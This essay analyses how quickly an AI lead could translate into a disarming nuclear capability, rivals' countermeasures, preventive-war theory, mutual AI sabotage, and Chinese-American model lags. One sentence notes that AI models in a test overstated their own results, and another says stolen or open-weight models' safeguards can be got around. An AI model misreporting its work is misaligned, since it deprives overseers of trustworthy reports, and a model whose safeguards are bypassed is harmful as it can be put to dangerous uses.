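Companies can produce commercial satellite constellations quickly once a design works. SpaceX announced its Starlink network in January 2015 and launched the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019. It had launched almost 900 by October 2020, when it opened a trial service. Production and launch took less than a year and a half, after more than four years of development.

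The volume of wartime production rose even faster. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. But the country had car plants to convert and idle workers to hire. Engineers had also begun designing nearly all of the important combat aircraft before the United States entered the war, so mobilisation increased production of things that people already knew how to make.

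Polaris, the first American missile for submarines, is the closest nuclear example. The Navy got approval for it in December 1956 and sent the first missile submarine on patrol in November 1960, less than four years later. To save time, the shipyard cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and inserted a section for the missiles. If AI had made that programme 1.8 times faster, as in the Amdahl example, it would have taken a little over two years. The gain would probably have been smaller, because a crash programme already cuts much of the waiting and paperwork that AI could remove.

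### A breakout in two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state could have the ability to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. The range is plausible in light of Polaris. In the ten-year example, a five-year timeline means that the desk work takes no time, and a two-year timeline means that the physical work is also cut by 60 per cent.

It also depends on earlier developments. Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and both the United States and China have built AI agents into their defence industries wherever they can. The timeline starts only once one of them is far enough ahead. Pimpale also calls it an open question whether AI can greatly speed up the design and production of military hardware on a vast scale, and notes that a surprise strike would need extraordinary coordination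 among many people without a single leak.

The estimate therefore supports the claim that a large and lasting AI lead could be decisive, but gives little support to the claim that a lead of a few months could be. A state seven months ahead would lose its exclusive access to the AI at least seventeen months before the fastest version of this build-up was complete. Pimpale answers that the lead would grow in the meantime, and that better AI would let the attacker overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next.

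Some economists and forecasters think the physical side could speed up far more. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could transform manufacturing in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, as an expert on a headset might guide a novice through a repair. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers twice as productive, better management would make organisations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double. Multiplied and rounded down, these gains give about ten times as much physical output within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. In the third, extremely small machines take over.

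This responds directly to the sceptics, because it speeds up manufacture, the slowest remaining step in the Amdahl example. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates annual doubling. It uses government tables of what every industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a podcast episode, gives the same figure even under heavy regulation, and adds that scarce raw materials would not be a hard limit. Both estimates rely on the same kind of tables, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and are less confident in its conclusions than usual.

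Even if the forecast is right, annual doubling doesn't make a lead of months decisive by itself. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, the leader has about 41 per cent more physical output than its rival. That is a large advantage in a conventional war, but far from enough to find every submarine. A country would need more than three years of annual doubling to increase its output tenfold. If growth kept accelerating until output doubled every month, a six-month lead would give the leader 64 times its rival's output. No industrial economy is known to have grown at anything like either rate, although American aircraft production shows that one industry can double yearly for several years when a government gives it priority.

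### Four classes of capability

The length of the lag depends mostly on what a capability needs besides the model. The ranges below are rough judgements for a state that treats the work as urgent.

| What it needs | Examples | Likely lag | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on existing data | Sorting satellite images, reprocessing sonar recordings | 1 to 12 months | Military image recognition in 2017 |
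| Changes to existing weapons | Guidance software, new fuzes | 6 months to 3 years; about 10 years for nuclear warheads | A Gulf War bomb, warhead refits |
| New sensor networks | Radar satellites, seabed arrays, fleets of underwater drones | 3 to 7 years | Missile-tracking satellites, Starlink |
| Large industrial programmes | Thousands of interceptors, new submarine fleets | 5 to 15 years; perhaps 2 to 5 with much better AI | Polaris, Sentinel, Columbia |

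The estimate for software draws on Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. Analysts in the Middle East were using its first programs that December, about eight months later. Models in 2026 are far more capable and need much less adapting, so a month or two seems possible if the model can already run on classified computers. Some cyber operations belong in the same class. The models that took over AISI's simulated company needed hours, though an attacker would first have to get into the real network.

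Software isn't always quick, though. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites, and in late 2025 its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers weren't acting on feedback from users, so unsolved problems accumulated. A control system has to work every time, and many other systems depend on it. A program that only gives analysts better leads can go into use earlier, because people can check what it finds. But if a program is meant to find every launcher, its reliability has to be closer to that of the control system, since a single miss could be disastrous.

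The range for existing weapons is so wide because nuclear warheads take much longer to modify than conventional weapons. In early 1991, American engineers made a new conventional bomb for deep bunkers out of surplus artillery barrels, and aircraft dropped it on Iraq within weeks. The engineers needed only a handful. Generous and colleagues write that even modest modifications to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. AI could shorten the calculations, but specialised plants handle the warheads a few at a time, and the United States hasn't tested a design with a nuclear explosion since 1992. An update to a missile's guidance software might take only a year or two, although engineers would want flight tests before anyone relied on it for a first strike.

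Sensor networks need a working sensor first. If the physics is well known, as with radar satellites, the timetable depends on production and launch. The moving-target satellites that the United States hopes to have by 2027 or 2028 are much closer than a design that AI has yet to invent, because work on them began years ago. A new kind of sensor takes longer. Pruet and colleagues mention that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. No one has confirmed a breakthrough. If one came, engineers would still have to turn the material into rugged instruments, and a navy would have to spread large numbers of them across an ocean.

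A missile shield is the clearest case of a large industrial programme. Golden Dome's planned interceptors would need replacing every few years, so production could never stop. The lag for such a programme depends as much on how much the attacker needs to build as on how soon the first piece is ready. Ten working interceptors would be enough to prove the design, but not to stop the missiles from a single submarine.

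A disarming strike would probably draw on several of these classes together, and the attacker would have to wait for the slowest essential part. Two countries with identical models could therefore take very different amounts of time to field the capability. The United States already has accurate submarine-launched warheads, attack submarines, seabed arrays and hundreds of reconnaissance satellites, so better software might improve all of them within a year. A country without that equipment would have nothing for the software to improve. The equipment a country built over the previous thirty years may matter more than getting a model six months earlier.

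### What a rival can see

States already collect far more data than their analysts can read. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the American agency that analyses satellite images, estimated that it would take eight million people to examine by hand the commercial images expected over the next twenty years. Militaries also keep years of sonar recordings, radar tracks and intercepted messages. This existing data is the best reply to the claim that deployment always takes years, because the satellites have already been launched, the sensors installed and the data collected. In the Amdahl example, using existing data would remove most of the physical work.

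No one knows how much intelligence the backlog contains. Old images can't show where a launcher is now, and analysts may have left many of them unexamined because they show nothing useful. The backlog is best for learning how forces habitually operate. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies using AI could find American forces because those forces follow patterns in how they operate.

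New hardware is hard to hide at almost every stage. A satellite constellation needs a budget, contracts, factories and dozens of launches, and anyone with a good telescope can track the satellites once they are in orbit. GAO publishes the planned number of American missile-tracking satellites and the quarter in which they should first launch. Rivals therefore get more than three years' notice and can start on countermeasures at about the same time as the contractors start on the satellites. More secretive governments also struggle to hide large projects. In 2021, researchers in the United States found a field of new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images long before China had finished building it.

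Better analysis produces hardly any of these signs. The model runs in an existing data centre, and the satellites pass over at their usual times. A spy or a careless official might still reveal the capability, as might a patrol aircraft that keeps turning up in the right place. During the Second World War, the Allies used decoded German messages to locate supply ships in the Mediterranean, and often sent a reconnaissance plane over the ships before attacking so that the crews would think the plane had found them.

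Hardware with a civilian purpose can also hide a military advantage. Pimpale suggests that a state might secretly turn Starlink into a radar constellation for constant surveillance, or disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre. Starlink's antennas were designed for communications, so the radar images might be poor. But the satellites are already in orbit, so a rival that counted launches would not notice the change.

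A hidden advantage is fragile because a rival can end it without knowing it existed. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines as a precaution. The Allies had been reading those messages for months, and after the change they could not do so again until December. A state that follows launchers through a pattern in their movements could lose track of them just as suddenly if a new commander changed the schedule.

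## How rivals respond, and whether a leader would use a temporary advantage

A government that knows its nuclear forces are exposed can do much more than change a cipher, and its quickest measures take only hours. R, the rival's recovery time in the window formula, is the time the rival takes to notice the danger plus the time its countermeasures then take to work.

### How quickly a threatened state can act

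These are rough estimates of the second part, for a government that treats the danger as urgent.

| Response | Likely time | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert, send out launchers and submarines, spread bombers | Hours to weeks | American bombers in 1962 |
| Change routes, hiding places and radio habits | Weeks to months | The German cipher change |
| Build decoys, netting and jammers | 2 months to 2 years | Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers |
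| Dig new silos or tunnels | 2 to 5 years | China's silo fields |
| Design and build new submarines | 4 to 20 years | Polaris, Columbia |

A nuclear power can disperse its bombers within days, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. The US Air Force spread more than 180 medium bombers over about 30 airfields, many of them civilian, and kept about an eighth of its heavy bombers in the air at all times. Decoys can follow within months, although a nuclear power would need better ones than Ukraine used against Russia. Ukraine received its first American HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, and by the end of August its wooden copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials.

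The quick measures wear out people and machines. American bombers carried hydrogen bombs on routine airborne patrols until 1968, when the Air Force stopped the patrols after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. Quick measures have to last until slower ones are ready. If launchers can stay in the field for 90 days and convincing decoys take 150 days to prepare, the force is exposed again for 60 days, unless units can take turns in the field.

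A rival's speed of response matters most when the attacker plans to hit its forces in their bases. Suppose the leading state needs three months to put its new software to use, and the rival notices after one month and disperses its forces in two weeks. The forces will have left their bases about six weeks before the leader can attack. The leader would have an advantage for several months only if the rival didn't notice or had a weakness that dispersal can't fix, such as a flaw in its command network or submarines that can be detected at sea.

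Some of the slower remedies are strange but feasible. The political scientist James Fearon lists several in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow. They could also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Building submarines beside a lake would take years, and putting nuclear weapons in orbit would break the treaty that bans them in space.

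### Adapting with and without an AI industry

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence mainly gives states time. A leader who isn't sure of catching all of a rival's weapons holds back. The rival uses the delay to protect its forces better, which makes the leader unsure again and prolongs the delay. But a state can use this time well only if its own technology keeps improving.

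The essay therefore argues that China is probably safe from an American breakout, even though it has only about a seventh as many warheads as Russia. China has its own AI industry and can use AI to automate its factories, develop new weapons and protect its leaders from AI-written persuasion. Russia has "approximately zero ability to compete in AI", so the essay predicts that its other forms of power will wither unless a country such as China supplies it with computers and advanced models. The smaller nuclear states are weaker still, and some depend heavily on a patron. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

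Suppose the leading state's AI defeats each new protective measure after two years. A rival that can develop the next measure in one year always has a replacement ready, but one that needs four years has a working measure for only two years out of every four.

The argument that a state needs advanced AI to defend itself against a rival's AI is weaker for hiding nuclear forces than for other kinds of defence. Fearon thinks a state without advanced AI would still have many options. He points out that no AI could predict a coin toss in a private room, so Russia could still hide its forces by moving them along random routes. Russia's networks would be harder to protect without an equally good AI model.

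The essay also cites the Soviet collapse to show that a country can lose to a richer rival without losing a war. But Russia kept a nuclear deterrent through the collapse and the poverty that followed. In 2002 its missile submarines made no patrols, yet nobody attacked it. A nuclear state in economic decline can lose its allies, its influence and even its form of government, but that doesn't mean another state could safely invade it.

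A state that can't adapt also has less reason to wait, so the country least able to catch up could be the most dangerous one to alarm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models.

### The American nuclear monopoly

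From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the obvious precedent for a state with sole access to a decisive technology, but the monopoly was less decisive than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and a trained team took around two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In the window formula, the United States had the invention from the start, but F, the time until it had a usable capability, was longer than the Soviet Union needed to build its own bomb.

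The early 1950s are a better test of whether leaders use a temporary advantage. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few ways to deliver them to American cities. Officials expected this advantage to disappear within a few years.

Some people wanted the United States to use its early nuclear advantage. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes airpower theorists who thought that attacking first would be highly advantageous because no defence could stop every bomber. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, also argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the American monopoly lasted. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned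 the speech, and days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that preventive-war thinking was much more common inside the U.S. government than people later remembered. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of that strategy paper in early 1950, considered the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. The paper still rejected preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. But he also asked officers what they would do, after winning, with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and by the end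 of 1954 his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

The advantage nevertheless affected American policy. In Trachtenberg's account, the United States avoided confrontation in the winter of 1950–51, when its forces were weak, and was much more willing to risk escalation once it had rearmed. A temporary advantage can therefore change what a government demands, even if it never attacks.

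Other cases mostly point towards restraint. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states rarely act on a temporary advantage. Germany had its best chance against France in 1905, when France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution, but it did not go to war until 1914, after Russia had largely recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but it never did so.

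In 2006 Lieber and Press calculated that a surprise American attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. Many analysts disputed this, but if they were right, the United States had the kind of temporary advantage that people now fear AI could create. It did not attack, and Russia recovered.

There are exceptions. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an oil embargo and American shipbuilding would only worsen its chances. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. The record suggests that the possibility of nuclear retaliation, even when uncertain, restrains leaders a great deal. But the record is short, and much of it concerns one country under a handful of presidents.

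### Why a shift in power can cause war

Fearon also helped to develop the standard theory of preventive war, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The reasoning goes like this:

1. War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win can both do better by making a deal that reflects the likely result.
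2. The deal lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. A state that grows stronger will want better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones.
3. The declining state knows this. It compares fighting now with the best deal it can get today plus the worse deals it expects later.
4. If the shift is large and fast enough, even a complete surrender by the rising state today can't make up for the later losses, so the declining state fights.

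Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for two years, and a war in the first year settles both. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance next year, and war would cost it 20. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20, or 140. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and nothing next year, because a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 isn't worth a war that costs 20. It therefore attacks now, even if the rival offers it this year's full 100.

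If the rival's chance of winning falls only to 70 per cent, the second year is still worth 0.7 × 100 − 20, or 50, to it. The rival can then gain up to 150 by waiting, so a deal is possible. Speed matters because the rising state can compensate its rival for a gradual shift in power but not for a sudden one.

In the AI case, each side could see itself as the one in decline. A state with a six-month window will lose its advantage when the window closes. Its rival could offer concessions but withdraw them once its launchers were hidden again. Before the window opens, the rival expects to become weaker, and the leading state can't credibly promise not to use the advantage it is about to gain.

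In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States could promise not to overthrow foreign governments. It could give its AI systems a rule against helping to do so, which would also require them to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. Delaney doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit on itself. A rival would also have to inspect the systems to know that the rule was there.

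Nuclear weapons change the result by raising the cost of war. If retaliation raises the cost in the example from 20 to 500, attacking now is worth −340, and no shift in power makes that attractive. The theory therefore predicts a preventive nuclear strike only if a leader believes retaliation will be small or expects waiting to lead to catastrophe.

### Trusting an attack that nobody can test

That belief would depend on a claim that intelligence officers and their software have located every weapon that matters. Fearon compares a first strike with a national air traffic system. Both are enormously complicated, but controllers run the air traffic system every day and can correct its faults, while a first strike happens only once. AI might improve the simulations used to plan a strike, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the new forecasts were better or just more convincing.

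The confidence a leader needs depends on the stakes. If success would gain G and failure would lose L, attacking makes sense only when the chance of success is above

L ÷ (L + G)

If failure would be 50 times as bad as success would be good, an attack is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds 98 per cent. A 5 per cent risk of one shared mistake, such as a decoy that fools every sensor, would rule it out. The leader would also rely partly on AI systems to report how well their own search had gone, and the models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results.

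Fearon thinks a premeditated attempt is unlikely for these reasons, and also because few political aims would be worth the risk. But the comparison changes if a leader expects the other side to strike. Suppose a country would lose 10 cities to retaliation if it attacked first, and 50 if it were attacked first. Attacking looks better once its leader puts the chance of a rival strike above 20 per cent. In peacetime, that chance is close to zero. In a crisis it could rise quickly, because each government knows the other is doing the same calculation. Fearon considers this mutual fear a more likely cause of war than a premeditated decision to exploit an advantage.

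Leaders also differ in how much they mind losing. In a discussion beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader pointed out that AI systems can survive a war as backup copies. The essay's author replied that actors who can rebuild easily, or who care mostly about the distant future, need a smaller advantage before they attack, and that a government with an automated economy might have less practical need to protect its civilians. That would lower L. Only a very unusual government would see things this way, but the 98 per cent figure depends on the stakes, which some leaders could value differently.

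### Threatening instead of attacking

A state with a temporary advantage might not need to attack. If its rival believes that a strike could succeed, the threat alone may win concessions, without the state having to test whether its software found every launcher.

Suppose a rival thinks that if it refuses a demand, there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader will carry out a successful strike, in which the rival would lose 1,000 units of value. Its expected loss from refusing is 50 units, so it should give up a disputed reef worth 10, but not its own survival as a government, which might be worth the full 1,000. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leader could use this by making one small demand at a time, supported by propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry. The essay also warns that this is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which demand will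 provoke a nuclear response. That decision may depend on a ruler's pride or fear of being overthrown. A rival that sees the pattern also has a reason to resist early, while it still has something left to defend.

Nuclear threats have a poor record. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Fearon observes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has had no noticeable success in forcing it to stop building them. In his chapter, he compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, which goes to whichever side will run the greater risk. North Korea's rulers would run very great risks to stay in power.

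Those examples don't settle the question, because North Korea can still retaliate and the American arsenal of 1948 was small. But a leader that proved it had found a rival's launchers would also help the rival work out how they were found.

### What fear alone can cause

Governments act on beliefs that can be badly wrong. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, with help from satellite photographs, it put the number at between 10 and 25. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defence, which could not have stopped a large Russian attack, seem to have contributed to the development of the Poseidon torpedo.

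A frightened government can also switch to launch on warning, which is a quick way to protect silo missiles if the country already has warning satellites and radars. If this adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the added risk over thirty years is about 3 per cent. The policy could last that long even if the fear concerned a window of only six months, because commanders rarely give up a faster response once they have it.

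In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI progress would make such mistakes more or less likely. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. For nuclear forces, Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in secret would leave a rival just as uncertain and give it less time to check.

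### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Raising the alert and building decoys both make R shorter. A rival could instead try to delay the leading state by attacking its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of such attacks, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They reason that a state would be in danger if a rival alone had superintelligence, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They argue that if governments expect sabotage, none will openly seek a monopoly.

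Delaney ranks possible forms of sabotage by severity, starting with cyberattacks on AI training and secret damage to data centres, followed by assassinations of researchers and missile strikes. The most severe is detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States, which could ruin electronics across much of the country. A government would probably start with the less severe forms and give its rival time to negotiate.

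Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because today's AI projects are easy to damage. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and few suppliers can make the best chips. They propose drawing a red line at the point where AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In most forecasts, getting from there to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to intervene.

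To estimate whether MAIM describes what will happen, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and divides the theory into three claims.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

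Multiplying these together gives about 25 per cent. The second claim matters when a lead is short, because a six-month delay would remove nearly all of the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates. But sabotaging a training run would not stop a model that is already sorting satellite images.

Several of the objections come from RAND. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, summarises those that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the larger threats aren't believable. They also saw no obvious moment to attack. And they argued that a country that gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well carry on. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI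 terror", in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually see who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to work. AI progress comes in small steps, some of them hidden, and a damaged data centre can be replaced. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong comparison, because MAIM works by prevention and doesn't need retaliation or even a known culprit. They liken it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. This supports the idea that states will attempt sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

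Poor intelligence is a harder objection to answer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a dangerous threshold, and that spies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of such cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct, so a government that acted on all of them would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. They want inspections and agreed warnings to reduce the errors.

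Formal modelling gives the theory some support. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Root (2026) treats the race as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. The prospect of wonder weapons and pre-emptive attack makes the situation less stable. These results fit the prediction that states will sabotage one another better than they fit the hope for a peaceful result.

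China may also have a better option than sabotage. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Mueller suggests that it might let the United States do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and concentrate on using them well, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. The Soviet Union likewise ended the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, not by sabotaging American ones, although TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares MAIM with the way the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese experts see the AI competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat.

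### Riding out the transition

Critics at RAND have proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, which a country can risk doing if enough of its weapons will survive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to the arrival of AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

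If this approach worked, it would weaken the case for acting within months. A government that expects to recover from a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, and a rival that expects this recovery has less to gain from a breakthrough. Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. As Mazarr accepts, promises alone would do little because the two governments trust each other so little.

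Resilience is expensive, and Mueller notes that a country has to pay for most of it in advance. An AI industry has so many parts that an attacker can look for one that is still unprotected. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney points out that someone who wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and would not use the strongest cyber security, so that rivals could see what was going on inside.

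A hidden submarine helps its owner retaliate but doesn't help it find anyone else's submarines. A hardened data centre might help with both, since the AI inside could be finding flaws in its own country's networks or searching for a rival's launchers, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which. A government that wanted to become safer without frightening its rival would therefore do better to start with decoys, backup communications and better-protected submarines.

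## What months of exclusive access, and a theft of model weights, would change

The best Chinese AI models of 2026 have been two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measures and how. No published figure covers the skills that matter most for nuclear forces, such as finding launchers in satellite images. Estimates of how long one country would be the only one with such a skill must therefore rely on tests of general ability or, at best, tests of hacking.

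### How long AI leads last now

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and looks at when Chinese models reached scores that American ones already had. It also compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluates individual Chinese releases. It examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, in July (CAISI 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

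| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
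| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two kinds of comparison overlap a good deal. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier closed models by Raschka's count.

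The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ because the lag depends on when it is measured. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

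The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured, because models come out in steps. Suppose the leader's models score 300 in January and 340 in July, and a rival's model scores 320 in August. The rival is one month behind if we count from the leader's next higher-scoring model, and seven months behind if we count from the next lower-scoring one. A smooth line through the leader's scores passes 320 in April, which makes the gap four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* prefers this method. Raschka counts from the next higher-scoring model, so those figures are probably low.

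Public tests may also understate how far behind the follower is. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, but not towards a navy's secret sonar recordings, so the larger figures seem a better guide for military uses.

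AISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched a four-month-old American model at narrow hacking tasks, but only a seven-month-old one at long attacks through a simulated network. An attack on a command system would look more like the long attacks. The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the newest American models still clearly ahead of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

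### Why secrecy could make a lead longer

All of these figures compare models that somebody has released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a secret military advantage would depend on the private dates:

real lead = public lag + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its model back

If the follower releases a comparable model three months after the leader, but the leader had held its model for five months before release and the follower had held its own for one, the real lead was seven months. If a model threatened a rival's deterrent, a government might ask for its release to be delayed much longer than OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra.

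The public lag may also be short because American companies sell access to their models, and a developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. A November joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own computers, researchers and data from what it gets from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

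Their distinction matters even more for a secret military model. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so a leader that kept its best model for its armed forces would cut off one of its rival's main ways of catching up. The lead could then grow well past seven months. The rival would also have much more reason to steal the weights.

Today's leads, though, are long enough only for software that runs on data the leader already has, and for some attacks on computer networks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States acquiring finished intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. According to the essay, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike. But with only a perfect design, rather than finished missiles, the United States would have needed years to build and test them, and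 the Soviet Union flew its own intercontinental missile in August 1957.

### What a copy of the weights contains

Model weights are a file that can fit on a portable disk, even for a model like Amazon's Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion learned numbers. Whoever copies the file gets everything the model could do on that day, including skills its developers never looked for. The developer's safeguards would then offer little protection. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, and the same would be true of a stolen model. The thief could also train it further.

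A thief still needs computers to run the model, and having more of them lets the model do more. Pruet and colleagues observe that many tasks a model fails when it reasons briefly become possible when it has enough computing power to think for longer. If the work on the Navier–Stokes problem divides evenly across computers, a thief with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power would have needed 37 days to do what OpenAI's agents did in 88 hours. A gap that large is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) put together. China's government could narrow the gap for one urgent project by pooling several companies' machines.

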